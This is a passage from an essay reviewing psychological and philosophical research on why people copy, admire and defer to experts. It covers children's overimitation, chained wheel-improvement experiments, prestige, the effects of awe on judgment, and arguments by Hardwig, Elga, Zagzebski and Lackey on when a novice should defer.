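Lyons and colleagues first trained 63 children aged three to five (49 months on average) to spot useless actions. An adult took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers, adding useless actions such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. The children said which actions he "had to do" and which were silly, and he praised correct answers. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again adding a useless action. He told the children they could get the turtle out however they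 wanted, and left the room.

Most of the 62 children in a comparison group, who had not seen anyone open the objects, left the useless parts alone. Lyons and colleagues report the effect of seeing a demonstration as an odds ratio, which was 5 for one object, 22 for another and 147 for the third. If 10% of children would have used a useless part without a demonstration, these ratios would mean that about 36%, 71% and 94% used it after seeing one. Children who had done best in the training were just as likely to copy as the others.

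The adult then told the children that the study was over and gave them a prize. Pretending to be in a hurry, he asked them to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. This gave the children a practical reason to be quick, but they copied about as often as before for two of the objects. For the third they copied less, but still used the useless part four times as often as the comparison group had.

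In another experiment, the adult warned 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra", like tapping with the feather, and told them to do only what they had to do. The warning didn't stop most of the copying, and these children did not copy significantly less than those who had received no warning. But each child saw only one of two objects, so there were about 15 children for each, and a moderate drop could easily have gone undetected.

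### Why people copy useless steps

Lyons and colleagues think that children who see an adult act on purpose automatically come to believe that every action is needed. On this account, a warning fails because the child sincerely believes the useless step is necessary. This tendency would usually help children learn about tools whose workings they cannot see.

To test this, the same 29 children watched the adult perform a useless action on one half of an object and a useful one on the other. When a connector joined the halves, many children copied both actions. When a gap separated the halves, they used the useless part no more than children who had seen no demonstration. Even babies expect that one object must touch another to move it, so the gap may have prevented the mistaken belief. This is evidence against a simple urge to copy everything, but the children may also have seen two separate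 objects and thought only one had anything to do with the turtle.

Another explanation is that children copy someone exactly to show that they want to belong. If so, they should copy a kind person more than an unkind one. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* found that children copied both equally at first, and preferred the kind person's method only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task.

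People also copy strangers who take no notice of them. For *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) put a puzzle box on public display at Edinburgh Zoo. As visitors approached, a researcher posing as another visitor opened the box, adding some useless actions. Most of the children and adults who then tried it copied every useless action, although they didn't know they were in an experiment and nobody had asked them to copy.

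Children may instead think they are learning a rule about how people do something. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) review evidence that children copy useless actions more when an adult introduces the task with an invented word ("this is how daxing is done") than when the adult presents it as a way to open a box. In the first case, they also correct a puppet that leaves out the useless action, saying for instance "You have to knock!", but they let the puppet skip it when the purpose is just to get the reward.

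A mistaken belief about how the box works does not easily explain these results, because the box works the same way whatever the adult calls the activity. Children also copy less when a useless action would destroy something valuable that belongs to someone else. If they were learning a rule, the warning to do only what they "had to" may have been ambiguous, since people have to follow rules too. But the adult had explained the phrase in a physical sense during training, by pointing out that the dinosaur would not come out unless he took off the lid.

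Age differences are another reason to doubt that a mistaken belief fully explains the copying. Keupp and colleagues note that children under two often leave out useless actions. Adults copy them even more faithfully than preschoolers do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*. Adults should be less likely to make such a mistake because they know more about how objects work, but they also know more about rules and manners.

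The amount of copying also varies between societies. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* reports that San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal children in Australia overimitated as often as children in Brisbane. Among the Aka, hunter-gatherers of central Africa, children aged four to seven overimitated far less than Aka adults or the children of neighboring farmers, though most still copied the useless actions.

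Keupp and colleagues say researchers increasingly agree that no single explanation covers every case. Hoehl and colleagues, who reviewed 54 studies, say experiments may exaggerate how often children copy what they do not understand in daily life. Mistakes in a playful test have no real consequences, and children may repeat everything to show that they were paying attention.

Whether a child is deferring depends on which explanation is right. A child who believes the useless step is necessary has accepted the adult's apparent judgment about how the box works, but one who is learning a rule or trying to fit in may know that the step does nothing, just as people can clink glasses without thinking it affects the drink.

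### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Henrich argues that people can develop good procedures without understanding them, by making small changes over many generations and keeping the ones that work. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one meter long. Each of the wheel's four spokes had a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, making 20,736 possible arrangements. Moving the weights toward the hub lets the wheel spin up faster, and placing them unevenly can give it a better start.

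French students took part in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterward, each student took a ten-question test, predicting for each pair of wheels which would reach the bottom first.

| | First student in the chain | Fifth student |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt | 123.6 meters per hour | 145.7 meters per hour |
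| Average test score out of 10 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The maximum speed was about 154 meters per hour, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap between their starting speed and that maximum. Test scores stayed the same. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved no faster, and most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Students who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors understood that factor better and the other one worse, apparently because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

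A team in Lyon questioned whether the test measured understanding properly. According to Springer Nature Communities' *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, every question offered the answer "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often might have chosen it a third of the time. If they did so regardless of what they knew, the highest possible average would have been 6.7 out of 10, and any improvement would have looked a third smaller. That could hide a small improvement but probably not a large one. When the team repeated the experiment with new tests that left this option out, understanding did increase along with speed.

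Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with 90 participants in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Test scores rose only slightly along the chains and had no clear relationship with wheel speed. They argue that this was the wrong test, because participants had practiced building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them. When they instead graded participants' written theories from 0 to 4, the grades rose over the first four generations, and people with higher-graded theories tended to build faster wheels.

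But each person in Gothenburg had read the previous person's theory, so someone could write a better theory by copying that one and slightly improving it, just as they could build a faster wheel by adjusting the one they inherited. To tell whether they understood the theory, researchers would have to ask them to apply it to something new, as in the picture test.

Olivier Morin told Scientific American for *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that even the original students had avoided arrangements that would obviously slow the wheel down, and that an imperfect understanding of causes is still an understanding. Together, the three experiments suggest that a chain of people can improve a device while only partly understanding how it works, and that they may learn something about it along the way.

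The wheel task is a poor model of preparing cassava in one important respect, because the students learned the speed of every wheel within a minute and could tell whether a change had helped without trusting anyone. Go professionals who adopt an engine's moves can also find out from later games whether the moves suit them. The cassava cook has no such test, and following tradition on faith would matter most in her situation.

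### Prestige as payment for access

A learner has to choose whom to copy. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, propose that natural selection favored people who could pick out the most successful individuals and learn from them. To learn a difficult skill, these learners needed to spend a lot of time close to an expert, who had little reason to put up with them. The learners therefore offered praise, favors and respect in return.

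Henrich and Gil-White call this behavior freely conferred deference. They use "deference" to mean more than accepting someone's judgment, so a learner who flatters an expert but disagrees with them is still deferring. A person who receives such deference has prestige. Henrich and Gil-White distinguish this from dominance, in which people give way because they fear force. Under their theory, people may feel admiration because it keeps them close to those worth learning from.

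Prestige also helps newcomers choose whom to copy. A newcomer who cannot yet tell a good hunter from a lucky one can still see whom everyone else listens to. This works only if at least some of those people have judged the hunter's skill for themselves.

The theory predicts that people will copy experts even in matters outside the experts' field. A learner often cannot tell whether a hunter succeeds because of how he makes his arrows, what he eats or when he gets up. If two of the hunter's 20 habits matter, a learner who copies ten at random has only about a 24% chance of getting both, while one who copies all 20 is certain to. When copying the useless habits does little harm, it makes sense to copy everything, and the learner may end up sharing the hunter's taste in food and his opinions about marriage.

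Henrich and James Broesch found some support for this in Fiji in 2011. They asked villagers whom they would ask for advice about fishing, growing yams and using medicinal plants. Villagers favored people with a reputation for success or knowledge in that subject, but a reputation in one of the other subjects also helped. Relying on a reputation from another subject can be reasonable, because a careful, experienced yam grower may well be better than average at fishing too.

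Other experiments suggest that people are more selective than the prediction implies. In 2012 Maciej Chudek and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds two adults. Bystanders watched one adult and ignored the other, and the children were more likely to copy the one the bystanders watched. But they copied her only in the activity the bystanders had watched, whether that was using objects or choosing food.

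Charlotte Brand and colleagues (2021) gave 397 adults an online quiz in which they could copy one another's answers. When participants could see who had been copied most on the same topic, they overwhelmingly preferred that person to whoever had been copied most across all topics. When the only alternative was to choose someone at random, they preferred people who had been copied often on a different topic. Prestige seems to extend beyond a person's field mainly when learners have no better way to tell who is competent.

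## What awe and admiration do to judgment

Henrich and Gil-White proposed that admiration keeps learners close to experts, but learners still have to judge what the experts say and do. Psychologists have run experiments on how awe affects judgment and how admiration affects ambition. Philosophers have asked whether admiring someone is any evidence that the person is excellent.

### Awe as a need to revise one's understanding

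Keltner and Haidt (2003), in *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion*, proposed that every clear case of awe has two parts. A person perceives something vast, and they cannot fit it into what they already understand, so they need to revise their understanding, which psychologists call accommodation. The vastness need not be physical, since a theory can be vast in how much it explains and a ruler in how much power they hold. Keltner and Haidt listed five other features that make some experiences of awe more pleasant than others: threat, beauty, exceptional ability, virtue and the supernatural.

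Keltner and Haidt suggested that awe can feel enlightening when people manage to revise their understanding to fit what they have met, and terrifying when they fail. One likely reason for the terror is that people rely on understanding a thing to predict what it will do and decide how to respond. Failing to understand something small and harmless, like a card trick, is only confusing, but something vast may be able to hurt them, so they have good reason to fear it if they cannot predict it.

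People may also hold on to their beliefs more tightly. *Awe as a meaning making emotion* describes this as a possible response to the disorientation people can feel when something challenges their core beliefs. Kasparov, for example, at first suspected that Deep Blue had human help with its bishop move instead of changing his mind about what calculation could achieve.

Immanuel Kant described a related experience in 1790, which he called the mathematical sublime. A visitor to St Peter's in Rome can look at one part of the building after another, but can no longer hold the first parts in imagination by the time they reach the last. This is unpleasant, but the visitor can still think of the whole, and even of infinity as a whole, which nobody could picture. For Kant, the pleasure of the sublime comes from discovering that reason can do what imagination cannot. His visitor can recover without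 learning anything new about the building, while a person feeling awe as Keltner and Haidt describe it has to change how they understand the world. Kant's remedy also seems less comforting when the observer is overwhelmed by someone else's reasoning, because then the observer's own reasoning has fallen short.

### Seeing intention where there is none

*Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection* (Valdesolo and Graham, 2014) reports five experiments with between 76 and 120 people each. In the first, participants watched either sweeping scenes from the BBC series *Planet Earth*, comic footage of animals or an old television interview. Those who saw the sweeping scenes afterward believed more strongly that God or other supernatural forces control events. In two later experiments, people in awe were also more likely to think that a person rather than a computer had produced strings of random digits.

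Valdesolo suggested in the Association for Psychological Science's *Experiencing Awe Increases Belief in the Supernatural* that awe may make people perceive a god, whereas people usually suppose that a god's presence causes awe. Valdesolo and Graham thought that awe makes people less tolerant of uncertainty, and that seeing an agent behind events relieves the discomfort. If so, awe would make it harder to judge a move like Deep Blue's 44...Rd1, which had no purpose behind it.

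The effect has not held up well in larger samples. In *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects*, Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues (2026) showed similar videos to 625 people online. The table gives the average scores.

| Measure | Awe video | Comic video | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awe felt, from 1 to 11 | 7.70 | 5.00 | 4.25 |
| Belief in supernatural control, out of 10 | 4.75 | 4.69 | 4.60 |
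| Seeing intention in ten number strings | 5.39 | 5.42 | 5.54 |
| Attitude to uncertainty, from 1 to 6 | 3.88 | 3.91 | 3.84 |

The awe video clearly produced awe, but the other scores barely differ. With more than 200 people in each of these two groups, the results are hard to reconcile with awe raising supernatural belief by more than about 0.7 points compared with the interview. In an experiment with 570 people, writing about a memory of awe had no effect on these beliefs and judgments either. A virtual reality trip from a university building into space also had no effect on them, though only 91 students took part.

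Awe may have faded while these participants worked through a long questionnaire. Graziosi and colleagues therefore repeated Valdesolo and Graham's first experiment with the original videos and questions, but with 300 people instead of 120. Belief in supernatural control averaged 4.75 after the awe video, 4.39 after the comic one and 3.99 after the interview. The difference between awe and the interview was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028), but the difference between awe and the comic video could easily have been (p = 0.29). Any real effect may come from watching something enjoyable rather than from awe. Valdesolo helped run another repetition, in person with about 300 people, and awe made no difference to supernatural belief.

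Graziosi and colleagues suspect that a short video produces too little awe to change much else. Another problem, judging by their measurements, is that the video did little to strain people's understanding. In the first online experiment, people who watched the awe video gave the vastness of the experience an average rating of 5.11 on a scale from 1 to 7, but rated the strain on their understanding at only 3.71. That is below the midpoint and not far above the 3.41 of people who watched an interview about architecture. Mountains look vast but are familiar to most adults, whereas a baffling chess move or a proof nobody can follow may look unremarkable and yet defeat every attempt to understand it. Most experiments on awe have used something closer to the mountains, so we can learn only a little from them about awe at another mind.

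### Awe and weak arguments

Earlier research suggested that people in a good mood accept weak arguments more easily. Griskevicius, Shiota and Neufeld (2010) expected awe to be an exception, because they thought its function was to help people take in new information. In *Influence of Different Positive Emotions on Persuasion Processing*, they found that awe did not make people easier to persuade with weak arguments. This makes awe look more useful than it does in Valdesolo and Graham's work four years later.

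In their first experiment, 398 students spent up to 12 minutes writing about a memory. One group wrote about seeing a panoramic view for the first time, a comparison group wrote about doing laundry, and the rest wrote about memories meant to produce one of five other pleasant emotions. Everyone then read nine arguments for a compulsory exam at the end of their degree. Some students got strong arguments, such as figures showing that graduates' starting salaries had risen much faster at a university with the exam. Others got weak ones, such as a professor's son asking his friends and finding that 55% of them liked the idea.

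Awe made the weak arguments less persuasive, by roughly half a standard deviation judging from the reported statistics, but did not change how persuasive the strong ones were. Amusement made the weak arguments more persuasive.

In the second experiment, 337 students read a short story and then an essay arguing that the average grade should be a C. In the awe group's story, the reader visits Paris for the first time and looks out from the Eiffel Tower. The other group's story was about laundry. The essay's arguments were deliberately weak, but it named a distinguished Harvard professor as its author. The awe group was again less persuaded, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Awe evidently did not make students more willing to take a professor's word. But every student saw the professor's name, so its effect on either group is unknown.

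If awe had no effect, each of these differences would still turn up by chance about one time in 30. Two such results are more convincing than one, but Graziosi and colleagues' work, though it did not test persuasion, is a reason for caution about small studies of awe. In another of their experiments, with 263 people, those who read a similar story about climbing the Eiffel Tower felt hardly more awe than those who read about an ordinary tower. In the conference poster *Persuasion Processing*, Parmley, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reported that weak arguments swayed people made to feel serene more easily than those made to feel awe. That fits the earlier result, but it doesn't show whether awe made people more critical or serenity made them less so.

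It is also unclear why awe would have this effect. Griskevicius and colleagues argue that it makes people examine arguments more carefully. Students in the awe group did list more thoughts about the professor's essay (about 7.2, compared with 5.1 after the laundry story), but students who listed more thoughts were no less persuaded. On average, the awe group listed about one more favorable thought than the laundry group and only 0.3 more unfavorable ones, so the extra thoughts were not mainly criticisms.

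### Awareness of what one doesn't know

McPhetres (2019), in *Oh, the things you don't know*, tested a more direct consequence of Keltner and Haidt's theory. If awe comes from failing to fit something into one's understanding, people who feel it should notice gaps in what they know. He ran four preregistered experiments with 1,518 people in total.

In three of four studies of awe, participants watched either a *Planet Earth* video or a comic video about animals, then rated statements such as "This activity makes me realize how much I don't know about nature" (quoted in the University of Rochester's *Does awe lead to greater interest in science?*). In the fourth, some students saw the northern lights in virtual reality. People in the awe groups consistently reported more awareness of gaps in their knowledge, and those who reported more awareness were also more interested in science.

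These studies are larger and better planned than the other two sets, but the videos differed in more than the awe they produced. Unlike a video of monkeys with comic voices, a nature documentary shows people things they have never seen, which could remind them of their ignorance of nature even without awe. McPhetres also found, in an unplanned analysis, that positive emotions in general predicted interest in science better than awe did. In a stronger test, researchers would induce awe or amusement, ask people to explain how something works, and check whether those who felt awe were better at predicting which questions they would get wrong.

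### Whether these findings conflict

A person can notice a gap in their knowledge, dislike having it and reject a poor explanation at the same time, so awe could have all three effects. What the person ends up believing would depend on the available explanations. Someone overwhelmed by a starry sky might turn to God or to astronomy.

The first two findings are still in some tension. People who cannot bear uncertainty usually want an answer quickly, so one would expect them to welcome a Harvard professor's essay, even a bad one. Griskevicius and colleagues based their prediction partly on earlier evidence that people who often feel awe need definite answers less than others do. Valdesolo and Graham, who also knew of this evidence, suggested that tolerance of uncertainty may grow over time, while "in the moment of awe" people look for an author behind what they see (quoted in Patheos' *Turning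 to God for reassurance in the face of wonder*, 2014).

That explanation is possible but may not be needed, because the finding it was meant to reconcile has mostly failed to replicate. McPhetres's results add to the doubt, since his awe videos had no consistent effect on his measures of religion and spirituality. The evidence is strongest that awe makes people feel ignorant, weaker that it makes them critical, and weakest that it makes them see intention in random events.

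None of these experiments shows that awe makes people defer, though it might, since awe makes people feel small. In another of Graziosi and colleagues' experiments, 188 people wrote about a recent event, and those who recalled being awed by nature agreed more strongly that they had felt the presence of something greater than themselves. But that feeling may simply be part of awe, and feeling small beside a canyon is very different from accepting someone's judgment, or even from being modest about oneself. An earlier study found that awe makes people humbler, but FORRT's *Awe and humility*, a record of replications, lists a failed attempt from 2024. People made to feel awe in that study disclosed the same balance of strengths and weaknesses as people in a neutral state.

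To test whether awe at a superior reasoner makes people defer to it, researchers would have to make participants feel awe toward the adviser. They could show some participants an adviser's most astonishing successes and others an equally accurate but duller record, then give both groups the same mixture of good and bad advice. If awe distorts judgment, the first group should accept more of the bad advice.

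### Inspiration and discouragement

People can admire someone's skill without finding it vast or beyond their understanding. In 2009 Sara Algoe and Jonathan Haidt compared admiration with gratitude, the feeling of seeing great kindness, and ordinary enjoyment. They asked people to recall events, watch videos, keep diaries and write letters. People who saw great kindness wanted to do good themselves, while people who admired a skill wanted to improve themselves and work harder at their own goals. Algoe and Haidt mostly measured what people said they felt like doing, so the work does not show that admirers went on to improve.

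Two years later, Niels van de Ven and colleagues tested performance and got a different result. They distinguished admiration from benign envy, an uncomfortable but not hostile wish to have what someone else has. Only benign envy went with better scores on a puzzle that asks for a word linking three others. When the researchers led people to think that self-improvement was possible, comparing themselves with an outstanding student produced benign envy and better scores. When people thought improvement was hard, the same comparison produced admiration and no extra effort, perhaps because people admire others once they have stopped competing with them.

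Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda showed in 1997 that a star's effect on how people see themselves depends on whether the star's success seems attainable. In one experiment, accounting students read about a brilliant accounting student who was about to graduate. First-year students who read the article rated themselves more highly than first-years who did not, and many wrote that it had inspired them. Fourth-year students, who had no time left to match the star, did not rate themselves more highly after reading it. In another experiment, the star raised the self-ratings of students who believed that intelligence can grow, but not of those who believed it is fixed. Stars outside a person's own field had little effect on that person's self-rating.

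Lockwood and Kunda concluded that people feel worse about themselves when they compare themselves with a star whose success seems unattainable. Their evidence that such a star doesn't inspire people is stronger than their evidence that people feel worse, perhaps because people protect themselves by deciding that the comparison is unfair or doesn't matter.

These results suggest that a gap that can never be closed should discourage people whose goal requires closing it. A young chess player who wants to be the best player of any kind, human or machine, will not catch up with Stockfish, however long they study. Lee Sedol gave a reason of this sort when he retired from Go in 2019, saying that even if he became number one, there would still be an entity he could not defeat. But a player who wants to beat other people can still hope to, and can even use an engine to improve. Shin Jin-seo, who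 studies with KataGo every morning, seems to be in this position.

Professional Go players improved after 2016 even though machines were ahead of them, which fits the second prediction. This is not a clean test, because discouraged players may have quit and dropped out of the data. Mathematicians may have more trouble finding a nearer goal. Go tournaments exclude machines, but once a machine solves an open problem, mathematicians can no longer be the first to solve it. Those who value solving problems should therefore be more discouraged than those who value understanding the solutions. Several of the mathematicians who responded to OpenAI's October release divided roughly this way.

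Losing can also lead people to overrate the winner. In a 1997 study by Mark Alicke and colleagues, participants took an intelligence test alongside someone who did much better, while an observer watched. The participants rated the winner's intelligence more highly than the observers did. Losing to a genius is less embarrassing than losing to someone slightly above average, so people who have just lost have a motive to exaggerate the winner's ability.

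### Whether admiration can detect excellence

In *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that people can recognize good persons by admiring them, before they can say what goodness is, just as people could point to water and talk about it for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H₂O. They then learn what makes these exemplars good by studying them closely.

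Zagzebski accepts that admiration, like eyesight, is sometimes mistaken. But people can check their eyesight only by using their senses, and she thinks they likewise have to start from the admiration they feel. They can test it by reflecting on whether it survives as they learn more about the person and whether other people they trust share it. If it passes, they have good reason to believe that the person is admirable. Her exemplars include the hero, the saint, and the sage, whom people admire for wisdom. If she is right, people might recognize a superior reasoner through admiration even though they could not reason that way themselves.

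An observer who cannot follow an agent's reasoning sees only its supposed results, and so can admire reasoning that never took place. Suppose a club chess player wins a tournament with a series of beautiful sacrifices, and the spectators admire how deeply the player thinks. Then the organizers find a radio receiver in the player's shoe, through which a friend had been sending an engine's moves. The moves are as good as before, but nobody admires the player's thinking any more.

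This problem is worse for reasoning than for the moral qualities that Zagzebski mostly discusses. A timid person can see that someone who runs into a burning house is brave, because they understand the danger and can imagine their own fear. But recognizing that an argument is sound takes some of the same ability as producing it.

Many people can follow an argument they could never have found. A club player, for example, can check a grandmaster's winning line after the game. They then admire the reasoning itself and can say what they admire about it. Roman Sauer was in this position when he recognized his own trick in two of OpenAI's proofs. Zagzebski's view is most convincing for reasoning that observers can follow but could not have invented.

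Observers who cannot follow an agent's reasoning have fewer ways to check whether their admiration is justified. They can ask whether others share it, but those people may be equally unable to follow the reasoning, like the admirers of Sperber's gurus. Observers can also look at the agent's record, but admiration based on that record adds no evidence, and someone who counts both will become too confident. Suppose an agent's record makes it nine times as likely to be a good reasoner as a lucky one, a probability of 90%. An observer who admires the agent only because of that record, but treats the admiration as a separate sign worth a factor of four, will arrive at odds of 36 to one, or about 97%.

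Even for moral qualities, people can test their admiration only against what they know. Zagzebski chose as one of her exemplars Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities, where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. Thoughtful people who knew his work well admired him for decades. In 2020, the year after his death, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche reported that he had sexually abused several women. Zagzebski could reply that the admiration ended once people knew more, which is how her test is supposed to work. But people who relied on the test before 2020 had no sign that it would fail.

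People can check whether they admire an agent's reasoning or only its results by noticing how they respond when it fails. A strong chess player can admire the idea behind a losing attack and feel nothing for a lucky win, while someone who cannot follow the game will tend to admire whatever won. If a person's admiration for an agent rises and falls exactly with its results, the admiration gives them no information beyond the results themselves.

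## When a novice should defer to an expert

A club player who admires a grandmaster's record still has to decide what to believe when the grandmaster says a position is lost. Most people face similar choices every day. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburetor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

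### Believing without the evidence

Hardwig argued that a layperson can be rational in believing something that only an expert can justify. The layperson needs good reason to think the expert has good reason to believe it, but may be unable to repeat the expert's work, judge its quality or even understand it. Hardwig had struggled with first-year calculus and suspected he could never follow the evidence for relativity, however long he studied. If that made his belief in relativity irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each could check a smaller share of what was known.

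Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who found 47 events involving charmed particles in more than two million pictures. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was worked out. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things based on someone else's evidence, or only the group knows them.

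He also held that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence, but the chain behind the Riemann proof ended with the programs that checked it.

Hardwig thought a layperson could not rationally refuse to defer to someone they acknowledged as an expert. The layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one. The main exceptions are cases where there are signs that the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. If the best experts disagree, the layperson should normally suspend judgment.

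Less convincingly, Hardwig denied that the layperson's reason is evidence for the claim itself, because the physicists' case for relativity gets no stronger when a layperson hears about it. A smoke alarm adds no evidence for someone already watching the flames, but it gives a person in the next room strong evidence of a fire. An expert's word can be evidence for a listener in the same way, and the listener then needs to know how much weight to give it.

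### Experts and gurus

The simplest rule is to adopt the expert's probability for a claim as one's own. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls this treating someone as an expert. He treats his weather forecaster this way, so if she says there is a 60% chance of rain, he believes that too. This makes sense only if she reasons well and has all the relevant information that he has.

Suppose he has secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain. The forecaster doesn't know this and puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should not copy her figure, but he can ask what she would say if she knew. If the answer is 40%, he should believe 40%. Elga calls an adviser treated in this way a guru, a different use of the word from Sperber's. The two rules are:

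- Expert: P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H)
- Guru: P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

Here H is the claim, P is the listener's probability and X is whatever the listener knows that the adviser does not.

Elga thinks people should rarely follow either rule completely. If his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. People also can't be certain that they have chosen a good adviser. Suppose a listener would put the chance of rain at 30% without the forecaster's advice, and thinks there is a 5% chance that she is only guessing. If she forecasts a 60% chance, the listener should settle on 58.5% (0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 30), assuming that a forecast this ordinary is equally likely whether or not she is guessing.

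*No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* argues that a listener cannot consistently treat each of two advisers as an expert when only one has spoken and also average their forecasts when they disagree, though this policy seems natural. Suppose 90% is the highest forecast that either Al or Bert ever gives. When only Al has spoken and he says 90%, the listener must believe 90%. But if Bert might say something lower, averaging would sometimes bring the listener below 90% and never above it. The listener can therefore follow both rules only if Bert always says 90% when Al does. The same argument applies to each lower forecast in turn, so the listener can follow both rules only if Al and Bert never disagree.

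### Letting an expert's judgment replace one's own

Elga's rules describe what a listener should end up believing, but not what should happen to the listener's own reasons. Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of political authority to argue for preemption, which means letting an authority's judgment replace one's own reasons instead of adding to them. For example, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing other reasons such as being in a hurry or worrying about a fine.

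According to Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, a person should treat someone as an authority when they judge, after careful reflection, that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves. Even a satellite navigation system can meet this condition.

Her main argument comes from Raz and concerns track records. Someone who makes more mistakes than an authority on some class of questions might form their own opinion first, then give the authority's opinion some extra weight. Sometimes this changes their mind. When they still disagree with the authority, they make mistakes at their old rate. Raz concludes that they can match the authority's accuracy only by following it every time.

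Zagzebski supports this with experiments described in Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018). A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. People tend to predict green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Rats always choose the more frequent option and are right 75% of the time.

### What the novice's own view is worth

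Suppose an expert answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a novice answers 70% correctly. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Novice right | 63% | 7% |
| Novice wrong | 27% | 3% |

As with the doctor and the diagnostic system, the less accurate party does best by always adopting the other's answer, unless they can tell which disagreements to override. If the novice overrode the expert in a random half of their disagreements, the novice's accuracy would fall from 90% to 80% (63 + 13.5 + 3.5). Raz is right that the novice should always defer to the expert here.

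But the novice's confidence should still depend on their own view. When the two agree, they are right in 63 of 66 cases, or about 95%. When they disagree, the expert is right in 27 of 34 cases, or about 79%. A novice who relied only on the expert would be 90% confident in both situations. The difference could matter to a patient who will accept a risky operation only if the diagnosis is at least 85% likely to be correct. This patient should go ahead if their independent judgment supports the diagnosis, and otherwise get another opinion.

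According to Jäger's survey of the debate, *Epistemic Authority* (2022), Katherine Dormandy has made the same point in general terms. An expert's belief together with a separate reason for a claim supports it better than the expert's belief alone. Elga's guru rule also gives these results. An expert who is normally 90% confident should move to 95% on learning that an independent judge as good as the novice agrees, and to 79% on learning that the judge disagrees.

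Arnon Keren, who otherwise accepts preemption, pointed out that a novice can also suspend judgment. This can be better than always following the expert if false beliefs do more harm than true beliefs do good. Suppose a true belief scores one point, a false one loses five, and no belief scores zero. Always believing the expert averages 0.40 points per question (0.90 − 5 × 0.10). Believing the expert only when the novice agrees averages 0.48 (0.63 − 5 × 0.03).

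Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgment too, and that the novice will do best by following the expert in this. But an expert who has not heard the novice's opinion cannot take it into account. Zagzebski does accept that someone who cares more about avoiding error than about finding the truth may reasonably suspend judgment more often.

All these figures assume that the novice's errors are unrelated to the expert's. Suppose instead that the novice agrees with the expert 70% of the time whether or not the expert is right. The novice is then right 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), nearly as often as before, but their opinion adds nothing to the expert's. The novice should therefore be 90% confident in the expert's answer whether they agree with it or not, as preemption requires.

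Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends preemption by arguing that an expert has probably already considered everything the layperson knows about the subject, so a layperson who adds that knowledge to the expert's verdict may count the same evidence twice. He accepts that preemption does not cover evidence the layperson has reason to think the expert lacks. In Elga's terms, Grundmann is defending the rule for experts, while his critics are mostly thinking of cases that call for the rule for gurus.

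A novice's opinion may be useful even when the expert has all the novice's evidence. Experts sometimes make careless mistakes, and a novice who works through the same evidence separately may catch a few of them, just as a child can notice a mistake in a parent's addition.

Lackey also argues that a novice can do better than always following the expert, for instance by making an exception when certain that the expert is wrong. Whether this works depends on how often the novice is right when certain. If the novice is right 99% of the time when certain, and the expert is right 90% of the time on the same questions, the novice will be right in about 92% of their disagreements. If the novice's rate is only 85%, this drops to 39%, and overriding the expert is a mistake.

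Zagzebski could reply that the expert was never an authority for the novice on questions that the novice answers better alone. But Lackey also objects that a novice who always let the expert's opinion outweigh their own reasons would give the same answers as one who discarded those reasons. The track-record argument therefore supports adopting the expert's opinion, but not discarding one's own reasons.

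### Rejecting an absurd pronouncement

If an authority's word replaces everything a listener knows about a subject, the listener seems to have no grounds left for rejecting an absurd claim. Lackey imagines a churchgoer who treats a pastor as an authority on morality. The pastor tells the churchgoer that women are morally inferior to men. The churchgoer has a great deal of evidence against this, but preemption seems to rule out using it.

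Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient is more confident that nobody should take so many pills than that the doctor is a good guide to health, and so stops treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient has weighed the doctor's advice against their own beliefs about medicine, which preemption was supposed to prevent. She adds that people raised in a racist group may sincerely judge that its teachings survive careful reflection, because the group has shaped the beliefs they rely on when they reflect.

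Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails. He compares preempted reasons to the apparent color of objects under a red lamp. Someone who learns about the lamp can no longer treat the objects' red appearance as evidence that they are red, however vivid the color is. Likewise, once a doctor's judgment has replaced a patient's own medical beliefs, the patient cannot use those beliefs to overrule the doctor.

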